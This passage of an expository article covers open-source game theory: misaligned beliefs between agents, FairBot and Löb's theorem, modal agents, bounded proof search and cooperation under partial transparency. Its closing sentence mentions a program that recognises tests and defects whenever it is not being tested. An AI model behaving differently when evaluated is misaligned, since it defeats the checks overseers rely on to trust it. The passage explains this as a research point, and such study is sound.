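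The map preserves every belief she can express, but not the fact that she considered only a Bob who thinks she is right. Kets requires a universal space to preserve such facts because losing them can change which actions are rationalizable. An analyst who wants to predict such agents' behaviour in every situation therefore has to consider all the type spaces.

### When agents are wrong about each other's beliefs

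Ann may also be certain that she and Bob have a common belief when they do not. In *Capturing Misalignment*, Guarino and Ziegler (2025) study an example in which Ann is certain that it will rain, certain that Bob is certain of this, and so on through every order. Bob is equally certain that it will stay dry and that Ann agrees with him. Each agent's beliefs are consistent, but if they have agreed to meet at the museum in rain and in the park in dry weather, Ann will go to the museum and Bob will go to the park.

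An ordinary type space can represent these beliefs only by adding two more types: a Bob who expects rain and an Ann who expects dry weather. These types exist only in the other agent's imagination, but nothing in the type space distinguishes them from the real ones. Guarino and Ziegler call the set of types the analyst considers real *misaligned* if some type in it gives positive probability to beliefs that none of the other agent's types in the set has. They prove that this happens exactly when the set is not belief-closed, meaning that some type in it gives positive probability to types outside it.

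Their solution is to give each agent a separate type structure. Ann's contains her real type and the Bob she imagines, and Bob's contains his real type and the Ann he imagines. Guarino and Ziegler prove that each agent always has a unique smallest structure of this kind.

Guarino and Ziegler apply these structures to speculative trade. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that, under conditions that include shared initial probabilities, rational agents do not trade merely because they have received different information. An agent who is offered a bet should suspect that the other agent knows something. Guarino and Ziegler show that such trade can occur if the agents' structures contain imagined types and differ from each other, even when suitably adapted versions of Milgrom and Stokey's conditions hold. So it is not enough for each agent to be certain that the conditions for cooperation,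 or for avoiding a bad bet, are common belief.

### Cooperation by proof

An agent that can read another agent's program can check what that agent will do instead of relying on beliefs about its beliefs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a player whose choice cannot affect the opponent's always does better by defecting. But if each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code, a player who changes their program can also change what the opponent does.

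The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a single extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program, FairBot. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

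It isn't obvious what two FairBots do, since each will cooperate only if it can prove that the other does. Write □φ for "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic", which arithmetic can itself express by encoding proofs as numbers. The answer comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955: if arithmetic proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. The proof of Löb's theorem has four steps:

1. Arithmetic allows self-reference, so there is a statement ψ for which it proves that ψ is equivalent to "□ψ → φ".
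2. If ψ has a proof, so does "□ψ → φ". Arithmetic can also check the proof of ψ, which proves □ψ. Together these give a proof of φ, so arithmetic proves □ψ → □φ.
3. Combining this with □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ.
4. By step 1, the result of step 3 is equivalent to ψ, so ψ has a proof. Arithmetic therefore proves □ψ and, by step 3, also φ.

Now let A be "Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bob's" and B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Ann's". The programs' rules imply □B → A and □A → B. If "A and B" has a proof, then so do A and B separately, which makes both programs cooperate. Arithmetic therefore proves

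□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, it also proves "A and B", so both programs find the proofs they are looking for and cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. A single finite proof is enough, so neither program has to work through an endless chain of proofs about proofs. The appendix of *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) restates the result as a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot makes FairBot defect too.

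### Provability as a restricted belief language

FairBot's rule can be written in *provability logic*, a small language with "and", "or", "not" and □, but no quantifiers. The logic is decidable, unlike general planning with dynamic epistemic logic. Barasz and colleagues study *modal agents*, whose choices depend only on what is provable in arithmetic about how the opponent acts against them and against certain simpler programs.

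The language includes negation, which caused the contradiction in Brandenburger and Keisler's proof. Negation causes no contradiction here because of the *fixed-point theorem*. If p is defined by a formula in which every occurrence of p is inside a □, then some formula without p satisfies the definition, and all solutions are provably equivalent. The theorem doesn't apply to "p if and only if not p", because p is not inside a □ in that definition.

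We can find the solution in stages. At stage 0, we count every statement as provable. At each later stage, we count a statement as provable if it was true at all earlier stages. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value determines what the program does. In the table, we apply this method to four programs, each playing against a copy of itself, where p means "the program cooperates".

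| Rule | Definition of p | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate if there is a proof that the copy cooperates (FairBot) | □p | True | True | True |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof that the copy defects | not □(not p) | False | False | False |
| Cooperate unless there is a proof that the copy cooperates | not □p | False | True | True |
| Cooperate if there is a proof that the copy defects | □(not p) | True | False | False |

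Arithmetic proves a statement of this language only if it is true at every stage. The program in the third row therefore cooperates, but arithmetic cannot prove that it does. The program in the last row defects, and arithmetic cannot prove that either. The language avoids contradiction by leaving some true statements about the programs unprovable.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, but arithmetic cannot prove this because it is false at stage 0. We can prove it by adding an axiom that arithmetic is consistent, which excludes stage 0. Barasz and colleagues use this stronger system in PrudentBot. It cooperates if arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it and the stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but, unlike FairBot, defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

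Modal agents cannot recognise a particular piece of code, so no modal agent can behave like CliqueBot. This restriction makes cooperation more robust. Two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

### How practical is cooperation by proof?

FairBot as defined above may search forever, so a usable version must limit the length of the proofs it considers. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves that two FairBots that search all proofs up to length k cooperate if k is large enough. If k is too small, neither finds a proof and both defect. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit, sufficiently large k as an open problem.

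In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to verify results about programs with limited searches. They proved the outcomes mathematically because running the searches would be impractical.

They also found that proving that a search fails can require a long proof. Suppose the program in the last row of the table, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that it defects, can search only proofs of length k or less. The search must fail, since otherwise the program would cooperate after proving that it defects. The program therefore defects, but no proof of length k or less can show this. A proof that the search fails needs only a few more steps to show that the program defects, so it can't be much shorter than k. This matters when an opponent cooperates only because its own search fails. FairBot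 may then find no proof within its length limit that the opponent cooperates, and so defect. In some pairings the outcome depends on an open question about how long such proofs must be.

Cooperation by proof is also sensitive to small changes in the rule. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compare the limited FairBot, which defects unless it proves that the opponent cooperates, with CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other when their limit is large, even though their default is to cooperate. The same argument that shows two FairBots cooperate also shows that two CUPODs find a proof that both will defect.

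Duclaux and colleagues answered, for their proof system, the open question of what happens when the limited FairBot meets CUPOD. The two programs are identical except that "cooperate" and "defect" are swapped. Swapping these words in any proof gives another proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail, and either way the programs choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and CUPOD cooperates.

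There is also no program that is best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. They argue that such opponents are unlikely to arise naturally, but they don't have a formal version of this argument.

Instead of searching for proofs, programs can run each other's code and copy the result. Levine explains that they can avoid an endless chain of simulations by sometimes cooperating without simulating first. If each program does this with probability 0.05, a chain contains 20 programs on average, and two such programs always cooperate. But a program that always defects can exploit them 5% of the time.

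All these methods assume that agents can read each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. A program cooperates if this distribution puts enough probability on opponents it would cooperate with. They tested eight simple programs, including the limited FairBot, and measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes.

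When the required probability was 0.8 and the information was about the programs' behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 led to mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. With a required probability of 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on the assumption Duclaux and colleagues made about proof lengths, which remain an open question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still allowed full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

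The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, the pure equilibria produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. For example, testing a program on sample inputs cannot support cooperation if the program can recognise the tests and defect whenever it is not being tested.
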